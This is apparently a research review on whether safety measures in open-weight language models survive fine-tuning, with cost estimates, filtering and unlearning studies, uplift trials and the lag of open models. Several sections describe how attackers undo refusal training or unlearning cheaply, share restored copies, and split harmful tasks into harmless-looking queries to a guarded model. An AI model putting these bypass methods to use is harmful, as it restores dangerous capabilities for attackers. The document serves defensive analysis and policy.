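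|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 13% → 85% | 5% → 97% | 7% → 97% |
| With SEAM | 2% → 73% | 0% → 96% | 1% → 93% |
| With TAR | 5% → 26% | 4% → 62% | 29% → 33% |

Kuo and colleagues' explanation is that both defences make it harder to teach a model harmful behaviour, but pretraining has already taught it the relevant knowledge. SEAM offered almost no protection on two of the three sets. TAR did better, but it is unclear by how much, because the paper gives a HarmBench success rate of 33% in one table and 77% in another that it describes as the same search. The paper's summary also puts the rates before the attack below 10%, which conflicts with the 29% reported for TAR.

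In these figures, a request counts as answered if any of 96 variations of the attack worked, so they overstate the success rate of a single attempt. But ten well-chosen variations reached about 85% of the full success rate on average. Kuo and colleagues also propose a defence that includes their attack in training. It lowered success rates by 10% to 20%, so the model was still far from secure.

### What the training steps cost

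Researchers usually report resistance as a number of training steps, from several hundred to tens of thousands. Even 10,000 steps would cost less than $20 for a model with eight billion weights. This rough estimate assumes that a step covers 16,000 tokens of text and that a rented processor performs 400 trillion operations a second and costs $3 an hour. Training takes about six arithmetic operations for each weight and each token, so each step takes about two seconds. The table also gives the cost for a model with a trillion weights, all of them active, which needs 125 times as much computing per step.

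| Steps | Time on one processor, 8 billion weights | Cost, 8 billion weights | Cost, 1 trillion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 32 seconds | 3 cents | $3 |
| 500 | 17 minutes | 83 cents | $104 |
| 10,000 | 5.6 hours | $17 | $2,080 |

On these assumptions, a defence that really withstood 10,000 steps would add $17 to the cost of misusing a small model and about $2,000 for a very large one. Even if these estimates were ten times too low, a novice with $30,000 could still afford the computing. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, which would lower the cost. Methods that change only a small part of the model can lower it further.

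Computing is only part of the expense. A very large model needs many processors at once and someone who knows how to use them. An attacker may also need suitable training data, unless ten unrelated examples are enough. Searching for a configuration that works could easily cost more than the final run. Repeating the whole *TamperBench* search, with nine attacks and 40 configurations each, would take 360 runs. At 500 steps a run, that would cost about $300 for the small model and $37,500 for the large one. Most attackers would stop at the first success or do most of the search on a smaller model, so these figures are probably closer to an upper limit than to a typical cost.

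Tamper resistance could still be worthwhile if it made attacks require more skill. A specialist may need several weeks to adapt an attack that defeats a simple defence in one run so that it works against a better one. But the number of training steps doesn't measure that time, and tests of tampering have no close equivalent to the expert hours measured for jailbreaks.

### One person pays for everyone

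When weights are downloadable, one person can pay to restore the capability and then share the altered model, so even an accurate cost per attacker would give the wrong b. If restoring the capability costs C and n attempts use the result, the cost per attempt is C/n. With 200 attempts, a $37,500 restoration comes to about $190 per attempt, and even a $1 million restoration comes to $5,000, which is within the novice's budget.

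The chance that someone does this depends on how many people have the weights. Let M be the number who could try, and s the chance that any one of them succeeds and shares the result in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that a restored copy becomes available is

P = 1 − (1 − s)^M

Write b₀ for the bypass share without a shared copy and r for the share of attackers who would find and use such a copy. By the end of the year, the expected bypass share is

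b = (1 − P) × b₀ + P × r

Suppose a hardened model has a b₀ of 5%, r is 90%, and each person has a one in 1,000 chance of succeeding and sharing. With 5,000 people, P is 99.3% and b is about 89%. With 50 people, P is 4.9% and b is about 9%, which is still above the limit of 5.6%. A defence that stops 95% of attackers can therefore fail almost completely once it faces enough people, even if the group spends very little in total.

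Several obstacles keep r below 100%. Hosting sites can delete altered models, and an attacker may not trust a stranger's file or may lack the hardware to run it. The file may also be less capable than its uploader claims. These obstacles could matter for a very large model, but they matter less for models that run on ordinary computers.

How likely people are to share a restored model also depends on what the developer suppressed. Many people dislike refusals for reasons unrelated to weapons, and a copy someone makes to avoid refusals in general may also answer dangerous requests. Far fewer people have an innocent reason to restore hazardous biology to a model that has unlearned it, so s should be lower for unlearning. This gives unlearning some advantage over refusal training even when both are easy to undo. But if training on unrelated examples can restore unlearned knowledge, people who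 adapt a model for ordinary work might unknowingly restore that knowledge and share the model.

The 90% in the running example therefore seems reasonable for a suppressed open-weight model that many people can run, and may be too low. To keep b near 5%, a developer would need to raise C beyond the means of anyone willing to share the result. No safeguard added after pretraining has yet done this under independent testing, which is the main reason to consider leaving the dangerous material out of the training data.

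## What it costs to restore a capability that was removed

Filtering means repeating pretraining, so a developer with a finished model may look for a cheaper way to get the same effect. The developer could train the finished model until it gives the same outputs as a model that never saw the dangerous material. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) tested this under ideal conditions and found that the capability remained.

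They trained one small model, with 100 million weights, on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and another on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one on text in both languages. At each position in a text, this training tries to minimise

Σ p(x) · log(p(x) / q(x))

Here p(x) is the probability that the English-only model gives to token x, q(x) is the probability that the imitator gives it, and the sum covers every token. The sum is zero only when the two models agree exactly, and in the experiment it fell close to zero. Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned both models on Korean for 500 steps. The bilingual model regained Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it, although the two had started with almost identical outputs.

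A model that started with random weights and was trained only to imitate the English-only model then learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. Lee and colleagues saw the same pattern in arithmetic, where the skills to remove were multiplication and division. Matching another model's outputs evidently doesn't erase a capability already present in the imitator's original weights.

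### Unlearning, then starting again

Developers call this kind of imitation distillation, and often use it to make smaller, cheaper models. Lee and colleagues realised that the model being imitated could have seen the data. They applied ordinary unlearning to a model and then distilled the result into a fresh one. The fresh model copied the harmless behaviour, and it resisted relearning far better than the unlearned model did, in some cases nearly as well as a model trained on filtered data. Distillation helped less when the unlearning was poor, as it was with RMU in the arithmetic test. RMU left the model with 62% accuracy on the skills it was meant to keep and 6.8% on those it was meant to lose, compared with 80% and 1.3% for a better method.

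Training a fresh model is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it. They call this method UNDO, for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs. The developer first applies unlearning, then changes every weight according to

θ_new = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N

and finally trains the damaged model to imitate the unlearned one. N is random noise, β sets its strength, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old weight to discard. For example, if a weight is 0.50, the noise is 0.30, α is 0.6 and β is 0.1, the new weight is 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.30, or about 0.22. When α and β are both 1, nothing of the old model remains.

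A higher α made the capability harder to restore but lengthened the repair. In the language test, resistance rose roughly in line with compute, and even an α of 0.2 helped. The arithmetic test needed an α of at least 0.55. At the strongest setting, UNDO matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% as much compute. A developer who would pay $100 million to repeat pretraining would therefore still pay $60–80 million. The larger saving is in labelling, because only 0.01% of the pretraining data needs labels.

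The evidence on dangerous knowledge is weaker. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion weights, and tested the model on WMDP's biology and cyber questions. UNDO slowed relearning in both subjects, but the model's MMLU score fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar balance of resistance and general ability. Lee and colleagues suspect they repaired the model too briefly, since they used only 0.015% as much text as its original pretraining did, and a company with the full data could test that explanation.

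### Filtering documents and single words

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tested filtering on a larger scale. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, leaving out text related to dangerous biology. A program first searched each document for words from a list that a language model had compiled from 24,453 biology papers. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these words to need further checking. The stronger of two filters discarded all the rest, about 8.4% of the main pretraining documents. The weaker filter also discarded all flagged documents in main pretraining, but in the last phase of training it used a small classifier to decide which ones to keep. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing as training the model.

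When O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP's biology questions without listing possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. They then fine-tuned the models on the 24,453 papers for up to 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. The attack stopped at 10,000 steps, so the test doesn't show how much training a full recovery would take.

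Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't restore dangerous biology knowledge to the filtered model either, so people who adapt such a model for ordinary work are unlikely to restore that knowledge by accident. The same training quickly undid Circuit Breaking, a method that scrambles a model's activations on chosen subjects much as RMU does.

Discarding whole documents is crude, since a long article may contain only one dangerous paragraph. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. A classifier marked the medical tokens in each document. In one version, the model could read these tokens but wasn't trained to predict them, and in the other, a placeholder replaced them.

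The main measure is loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to each actual next token. A lower loss means better predictions. The largest model trained with placeholders predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. For document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. The placeholder model also scored about as well as guessing on two medical licensing and entrance exams.

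The figure of 7,000 describes how little the model knows at release, but it is a poor predictor of how long the model takes to teach. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models on medical papers until each matched the unfiltered model's loss. Compared with a model treated with RMU, the placeholder model needed 13 times as many tokens, the version that could read the medical tokens needed three times as many, and the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many.

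### When the labels are wrong

Filters make mistakes, and a model can learn from what they miss. Rathi and Radford deliberately mislabelled some tokens and found that even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by filtering more aggressively, but this also removes more harmless text.

Another approach keeps the doubtful material but controls where in the model the knowledge ends up. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) does this with Selective GradienT Masking (SGTM), which reserves a small group of weights for the dangerous subject. Training text that is clearly about that subject changes only the reserved weights. On clearly harmless text, the model runs with the reserved weights switched off, so it learns to work without them. Doubtful text can change every weight. After training, the developer sets the reserved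 weights to zero.

The rest of the model could still learn the subject from doubtful or mislabelled text. But once the reserved weights have begun to specialise, unlabelled text on the same subject tends to change mainly those weights. Shilov and colleagues showed this with children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove. As they hid more of the Spanish labels, filtering lost its effect faster than SGTM did. Less of the unlabelled Spanish leaked into the other weights as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, though these are tiny models.

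They then trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia, using SGTM to remove its knowledge of biology. An attacker had to fine-tune this model on 92 million tokens to match the biology loss of a model trained on everything. Recovery took 85 million tokens when a filter had removed only biology articles from the training data, and 92 million when the filter had also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. After RMU, it took only 13 million. SGTM matched the stricter filter in resisting recovery while preserving more knowledge of neighbouring subjects, but it slowed general training by 6%.

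*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extends this idea to several subjects at once. Its method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds a small removable module for each subject to every layer of the model. On virology text, for example, training always updates the virology module but updates the shared weights only half the time. On general text, training always updates the shared weights, and a randomly chosen module is included one time in five so that the shared weights work with or without it. The developer can later switch any combination of modules on or off.

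Roland and colleagues tested modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, in models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. They measured each model by the share of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss. With a module switched off, GRAM's results were close to those of filtering at every size, before and after fine-tuning. When only half the training data had labels, a GRAM model with 800 million weights did as well on the removed subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, while a filtered model did as well as one 85% of the way through. Both percentages are high partly because much of the improvement on any text comes from learning ordinary language.

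The fine-tuning attack in these tests used only about half a million tokens. Roland and colleagues expect that more training would restore part of the capability, as it would in a filtered model. Their result shows that GRAM works about as well as filtering against a weak attacker, but not how well it would work against a strong one.

GRAM's protection also depends on where the developer keeps the modules. If the served model contains them, anyone who steals all its weights can switch them back on. The developer has to delete them before an open release.

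### Why the recovery figures differ so much

*DETER* reports recovery costs far below all of these. It describes training models with 113 million to 1.03 billion weights on filtered web text, with medicine as the subject to remove. The method, also called DETER, adds a step that works against medicine. If θ stands for the weights and η for the size of an ordinary training step, a simplified version is

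θ → θ − η · ∇L(filtered text), at every step

θ → θ + c · η · ∇L(medical text), at every 50th step

∇L points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Ordinary steps move against it to improve predictions, while the extra steps move along it to make medical predictions worse. The multiplier c was 5 for most models and 3 for the largest. The extra steps add about 2% to the computation.

In the largest models, an attacker needed to train a filtered model on only 0.10 million tokens of medical papers to match the unfiltered model's loss on such papers. For the DETER model, the attacker needed 2.09 million tokens, about twenty times as many. But O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted training on 305 million tokens. The studies measured recovery differently, as the table shows.

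| Study | Largest model (weights) | Subject removed | Measure of recovery | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 2 billion | Korean, arithmetic, WMDP subjects | Speed of relearning | Close to filtering for Korean and arithmetic |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Dangerous biology | Answers to WMDP questions | Resisted 305 million tokens |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medicine | Loss on medical papers | 13 times as many tokens as RMU |
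| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | Loss on biology text | 92 million tokens |
| Roland and colleagues | 5 billion | Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, Lisp | Loss after 0.5 million tokens | Close to filtering |
| *DETER* | 1.03 billion | Medicine | Loss on medical papers | 2.09 million tokens |

Most of the difference probably comes from what counts as recovery. In *DETER*, the filtered model's loss on medical papers started only 0.21 above the unfiltered model's, so an attacker had only a small gap to close. Both models had learned from educational web pages and had seen few articles in the style of a medical journal. The 0.10 million tokens amount to just two or three training steps, which may have taught the filtered model the style of these papers but little of their content.

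Measurements on a smaller model, with 521 million weights, support this explanation. Before fine-tuning, the filtered model's loss on the correct answers to medical questions was 1.37 higher than the unfiltered model's. By the time the filtered model matched the unfiltered one on medical papers, this gap had grown to 1.54, which means it typically gave each token of a correct answer about a fifth of the probability that the unfiltered model did. The model would not have recovered at all by O'Brien and colleagues' standard, which is answering questions.

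In the Wikipedia experiment, by contrast, the unfiltered model was trained on thousands of Wikipedia's biology articles, and an attacker had to make up for all of them. That would explain why a much smaller model needed 85 million tokens or more to recover.

Differences in scale account for some of the remaining gap. The largest models in *DETER* saw about 20 billion tokens in pretraining, so 0.10 million is 0.0005% of their training. The 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* are 0.055% of 550 billion. Measured as a share of training, the gap shrinks from about 3,000 times to about 110 times. The attack in *DETER* was also stronger, because the attacker tried many learning rates and kept the one that worked fastest, while *Deep Ignorance* used a fixed rate. Similar searches have broken other safeguards, so a more careful attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models may need fewer than 305 million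 tokens.

In *DETER*, restoring the capability took 0.15 million tokens when RMU was applied to an already filtered model, against 0.10 million with filtering alone. This shows only that unlearning adds a little to filtering, not that RMU is better on its own. Rathi and Radford, and Shilov and colleagues, both found RMU easier to undo than filtering.

Comparisons within one study are safer than comparisons between studies, and they consistently favour changes made during pretraining. It is less clear how this advantage grows with model size. Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models fell further behind unfiltered ones on the missing subject, as did Roland and colleagues. But in *DETER*, the number of tokens needed to restore the capability in a filtered model fell slightly with size, from 0.13 million to 0.10 million, while the number for the DETER models rose from 0.39 million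 to 2.09 million. When the attack continued to 16 million tokens, the largest DETER model was still worse at medical questions than the document-filtered model but no longer worse than the token-filtered one. Nobody has published such a test on a model as large as today's leading ones.

### A high ratio and a small bill

A filtered model never had the capability, apart from whatever the filter missed, so it meets Google DeepMind's standard for removal almost by definition. The DETER models go further, since they are harder to teach than a model that never saw the material. We can't tell from this how much an attacker would have to spend to give either kind of model the capability.

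Under the earlier assumptions about a rented processor, fine-tuning a model with 6.9 billion weights on 305 million tokens takes about nine hours and costs about $26. Sixty processors could finish in about nine minutes for a similar price. Fine-tuning a trillion-weight model on the same number of tokens would cost about $3,800, which a novice could still afford. Training the smaller model from scratch would cost about $47,000 by the same estimate, so an attacker who can start from a filtered model saves nearly all of that.

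O'Brien and colleagues accept this objection, noting that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands more at little extra cost. They think getting suitable training text may be harder. Li and colleagues spent more than $200,000 on the WMDP questions and training documents, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a good dataset for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need considerable expert help. Dangerous material would probably be harder to collect than the fairly harmless substitute in WMDP.

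The argument is plausible for novices. Someone who can tell a sound laboratory method from a useless one already has much of the knowledge the model would provide, so filtering may stop the people who have most to gain from the model. The medical results also suggest that training on many general papers isn't enough, at least at first, since a model can learn to predict the papers without getting better at answering questions.

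But the $200,000 included writing and checking thousands of exam questions, which an attacker doesn't need. Attackers also don't each have to build a dataset, because one person can share the text or the restored model with everyone else. O'Brien and colleagues say that nobody understands well how the effort put into a dataset affects what a model learns. Until someone measures this, a developer can't tell whether data costs would stop a small terrorist group or only an impatient amateur.

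In the running example, removal gives a bypass share of 5%, just under the limit of 5.6%, so sharing of restored copies would have to be very rare. Suppose that 5,000 people have the skill and the weights to restore the model, and that 90% of attackers would find and use a shared copy. The developer then stays within the limit only if each of the 5,000 has less than about a one in 770,000 chance each year of restoring the model and sharing it. If the bypass share without a shared copy were 1%, the developer could tolerate a chance of about one in 95,000.

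### Dangerous text in the prompt

An attacker may not have to train the model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when the abstract was included. They lacked the facts but could still use text they were given, so a search tool or a folder of papers can replace some of the missing knowledge.

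Adding Circuit Breaking prevented this, because it disrupted the model's handling of the subject even when the answer was in the prompt. But every combination of defences failed when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models and then supplied the abstracts, which anyone who downloads the weights can also do.

This test probably overstates how well a prompt can replace removed knowledge. The questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, so they measured reading more than reasoning. A novice planning an attack would have to find the right papers, notice what they leave out and combine them correctly. Larger models might do more of this work. Rathi and Radford warn that very capable models could learn a missing subject from a few examples in a prompt or from the few documents that a filter misses.

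Help from papers also adds to the effective bypass share. If 5% of attackers restore the full capability and papers give a fifth of the others a quarter of the full uplift, the share is about 9.8%, and removal fails in the running example.

The developer of a served model can also limit what the search tool returns and screen the documents that users upload. Rathi and Radford add that a model without the knowledge has to reason about the subject at length before it answers, which gives monitors more text to check.

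### Knowledge and attitudes

Filtering has worked less well when the aim is to change how a model behaves. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. These models were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than unfiltered ones, and a few bad examples in the prompt could also make them misbehave. Earlier studies had found that removing toxic text sometimes made models easier to attack.

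O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the difference depends on how much precise information the behaviour needs. A method for altering a virus consists of exact facts from a small number of documents, and a model that wasn't trained on them can't easily guess them. Insulting someone, or trying to comply with a harmful request, takes no special facts, so a model can put the behaviour together from ordinary language. They offer this as speculation, but it fits the results so far.

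A related worry is that a model needs to know about a subject to refuse questions on it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with placeholders refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Removal can therefore make refusal training work better, depending on how the developer removes the material.

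### What legitimate users lose

The formula for added harm doesn't count the loss to people who need the missing knowledge, so a developer has to weigh that loss separately. Doctors, vaccine researchers and biology students would all get worse answers from a model that had lost much of its knowledge of biology.

Filters that catch nearly all dangerous documents also catch many harmless ones. According to Shilov and colleagues, the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* finds 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. The filter in *DETER* removes 99% of medical documents, but only 45% of what it removes is medical. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues saw no damage to unrelated abilities, but biology is related to the filtered material, so their result doesn't rule out damage there.

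*DETER* gives the clearest figures on a related subject. The table shows how far the typical probability of each token in a correct answer falls below the unfiltered model's, calculated from the paper's loss measurements for its largest models.

| Method | Medicine | Biology | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 72% | 36% | 3% |
| Token filtering | 95% | 64% | 11% |
| Document filtering with RMU | 99% | 68% | 15% |
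| DETER | 98% | 45% | 15% |

All four methods damage knowledge of biology much more than knowledge of other subjects. The figures are drops in probability, so a drop of 36% doesn't mean that 36% of answers become wrong. When Rathi and Radford compared token filtering and document filtering at equal loss of medical knowledge, token filtering did less damage to biology. Its drop in biology is larger in these figures, but it also removed much more medical knowledge.

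One way to limit the loss is to give the public a filtered model and vetted users a complete one, as Rathi and Radford suggest. The developer wouldn't have to pay for two full training runs, because it could teach the filtered model the missing material afterwards. That would be a modest expense for the company but a large one for an attacker. GRAM could serve both groups from one model. In Roland and colleagues' test with five combinations of subjects, it needed a fifth of the training that separate filtered models would have taken. With either approach, doctors and virologists would have to prove a legitimate need, and some who could wouldn't bother.

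### Cyber skills and ordinary programming

Separating cyber-attack skills from useful ones is harder still. A programmer looking for a flaw to fix reads code the same way as someone looking for one to exploit, and the exploit is itself a program. If O'Brien and colleagues are right that filtering works for precise knowledge found in few documents, it should work badly here, because a model can learn most of what it needs from the enormous amount of ordinary code in its training data. Li and colleagues' early unlearning results also suggest this, since fine-tuning on general text about computing restored a model's score on the cyber questions.

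Roland and colleagues isolated a cybersecurity module, but its training text consisted of research papers. The shared part of the model still learned from general code, and the tests measured how well the model predicted papers about security, not whether it could find a flaw in real software. Roland and colleagues caution that a clean separation may be impossible by any method when a dangerous capability overlaps heavily with a useful one.

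A developer could still filter out collections of working exploits and detailed accounts of past attacks. That might slow a weak model down, but a model that programs well can often work out an exploit from the code alone. Filtering deeply enough to prevent this would probably also remove the model's ability to debug and defend software, which many customers pay for. A developer may therefore be unable to remove the capability for cyber-attacks and still have a useful product, and may have to rely on restricting who can use the model and keeping its weights secure.

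## Whether the adversary could get the same help elsewhere

Restricting a model prevents harm only if attackers have nothing equally good to turn to. The uplift, Δp, therefore depends on the same attacker's chance of success without this model. In the running example, that chance is 1 in 10,000, which assumes that the only alternatives are a library and a search engine. If attackers can already download another model that gives most of the same help, the uplift is smaller.

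The table changes only the alternative and keeps the rest of the running example, including the 1 in 1,000 chance of success with the full capability.

| Chance of success with the best alternative | Δp | Added deaths a year, no safeguard | Limit on b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in 100,000 | 0.0009 | 1,800 | 5.6% |
| 40 in 100,000 | 0.0006 | 1,200 | 8.3% |
| 80 in 100,000 | 0.0002 | 400 | 25% |
| 95 in 100,000 | 0.00005 | 100 | no limit |

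In the last row, the developer's threshold does not require removal. Removal would also barely reduce the harm to the public, because attackers would cause 1,900 expected deaths a year without the model and 2,000 with it. But a suppressed model with downloadable weights and a bypass share of 90% meets the threshold only once other sources supply about 94% of the uplift.

A rival model behind an interface counts as an alternative only for attackers who can get past its safeguards. If 2% of attackers can bypass the safeguards of an equally capable rival, the average chance of success rises from 10 to about 12 in 100,000, and the developer's position hardly changes. If 90% can, the limit on b rises to about 56%. Timm and colleagues put the cost of a universal jailbreak of one leading model at $58, which suggests that the second case is plausible.

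### The marginal-risk framework

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what people could already do without it. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) thought that researchers disagreed about open-weight models partly because each study covered a different part of this comparison. They adapted threat modelling from computer security into six steps. An analyst identifies the threat and who poses it, describes the risk that exists without open models, and describes the existing defences against it. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, assesses how easily people could defend against the added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

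Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies against these steps and found six incomplete. They concluded that the studies couldn't show by themselves that open models had increased the risk, not that the studies were wrong. A study without a baseline also can't show that the risk stayed the same, though people who cite the framework to argue against restrictions sometimes write as if it could.

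Kapoor and colleagues reached different conclusions in their two worked examples. They found considerable marginal risk for sexual images of real people made without consent, because an altered open model lets a non-expert do what used to take skill with Photoshop. They found low marginal risk for software that finds security flaws automatically. Attackers already had such tools, defenders could use the models too, and the researchers knew of no evidence that anyone had successfully used open models to find flaws for malicious purposes.

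The verdict on security flaws assumed that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. By late 2026 that assumption looked doubtful. *Open-weight models*, a list of studies from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, includes an October 2026 test of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. Although this was a test rather than a real crime, evidence of this kind was missing in 2024.

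The US government's NTIA used marginal risk as its standard in its July 2024 report on open weights. It counted a risk as marginal only if the risk was greater with open weights than with closed ones, was greater than the risk from existing technology such as search engines and smaller models, and came from future releases rather than weights already public. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes the agency as calling the quantities involved "extremely difficult" to measure. NTIA (2024) therefore recommended that the government monitor open models but not restrict them yet.

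The agency recognised a weakness in waiting for evidence. Researchers mostly study models that developers have already released, so the evidence that would justify withholding a model may appear only after anyone can download it.

Developers have since begun making baseline comparisons themselves. OpenAI, for example, compared gpt-oss with other open models. But *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reports that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what is available elsewhere. A comparison made at release also goes out of date as people fine-tune the model, so the framework recommends setting triggers for repeating it.

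The dispute has partly moved to how well society can defend itself. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, replies that a ransomware crew can change tactics within a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt. Delangue could be right about some harms and Papadatos about others.

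### A laboratory trial with novices

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give a model to some people, withhold it from others and see who succeeds. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues did this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They were randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI, and the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

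On the trial's main measure, four people with the models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, but with so few successes the 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The results are therefore consistent with the models cutting a novice's chances to about a quarter or more than doubling them.

Participants who had the AI models were ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and 68.8% of them completed the cell-culture task, compared with 55.3% of the others. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the planned one.

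Completion rates were lower than Hong and colleagues had planned for (18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it) and lower than outside forecasters expected (12% and 27%). At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Participants struggled where the models gave them wrong genetic sequences or materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and people who used the models more did no better at cell culture than those who used them less.

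The pooled estimate for the core tasks is a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The running example assumes a ratio of ten. Replacing ten with 1.32 reduces the added harm from 1,800 expected deaths a year to 64, so the developer needs no safeguard. At the top of the interval, the added harm is 270 expected deaths a year and the limit on b is 37%. This substitution is rough because the participants did separate tasks in a stocked laboratory, while an attacker would have to find equipment and carry out the whole project. It still suggests that a tenfold uplift for novices was too high an assumption for the models of mid-2025.

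The trial by Hong and colleagues provides much less evidence about the models of 2026. They warn against treating their result as a worst case for frontier models, because newer tools make fewer errors in handling sequences and people are getting better at using AI. The trial also excluded trained scientists, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question.

Another obstacle is that the control group had no AI, so the trial measured uplift over the internet, whereas an attacker today can also download a model. On Epoch AI's general index of capability, GPT-5, which participants could use from August 2025, scores 150.0. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scores 151.6. If the index is a fair guide to biology, the group with AI in 2025 had about as much help as an attacker can get today without a leading closed model. To estimate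 Δp for a new model, someone would have to repeat the trial and let the control group use the best open-weight model.

### How soon open models catch up

Open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by several months. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the average lag since January had been four months, or eight points on its index, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

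Open models seem to lag further behind closed ones in cyber-attacks. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of this lag in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On short tasks, GLM-5.2, then the strongest open model AISI had tested, matched closed models from four months earlier. In simulated attacks on company networks, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months. Epoch AI's estimate from October 2026, based on the newer GLM-5.3, is six to seven months, so it isn't clear that the lag is still shrinking.

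These figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. AISI also cautions that its estimate doesn't predict when open models will match the large jump from Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber*, the later model Kimi K3 set a new record for open-weight models in tests by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but was still far behind the leading US models at developing exploits. Kimi K3 helped with attacks without refusing.

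The lag limits how long removal helps. Suppose a leading developer releases its weights, and removal would hold the bypass share at 5% where suppression would leave it at 90%. In the running example, removal then prevents 1,530 expected deaths a year. If an unrestricted open model catches up after four months, removal prevents only 510 in total, or about 890 if catching up takes seven months. Once that model has caught up, attackers can use it instead, and removal from the first model prevents almost no further deaths.

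Even these totals assume that attackers who fail during the gap don't try again with the newer model, and a patient attacker can wait for it. A delay is still valuable if someone uses it to strengthen defences, and AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed models. A company that repairs its software in those months stays protected against the flaws it fixed. But four months is a short time to develop a vaccine, and hardly anyone could also manufacture and distribute one in that time.

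The lag in one removed capability may also differ from the general lag between open-weight and frontier models. If every leading open-weight developer filtered dangerous biology out of its training data, open models could match the frontier in programming and mathematics while staying years behind in that subject. One capable developer that didn't filter would close the gap. How long removal delays an adversary therefore depends mostly on other companies' choices. That delay can't be estimated from AISI's cyber figures, because the institute says they don't apply to other capabilities.

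### Combining a weak model with a strong one

An attacker can combine an open model that is too weak on its own with a closed model that refuses harmful requests. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) studied this kind of attack. The weak model runs on the attacker's own machine and answers anything it can. The strong model is behind safeguards, so the attacker asks it only questions that look harmless and has the weak model combine the answers.

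Write r_weak for the share of harmful tasks that the attacker completes with the weak model alone, and r_attack for the share completed with both. The uplift from the strong model is

Δ = r_attack − r_weak

This is the same idea as Δp, with a downloadable model as the alternative.

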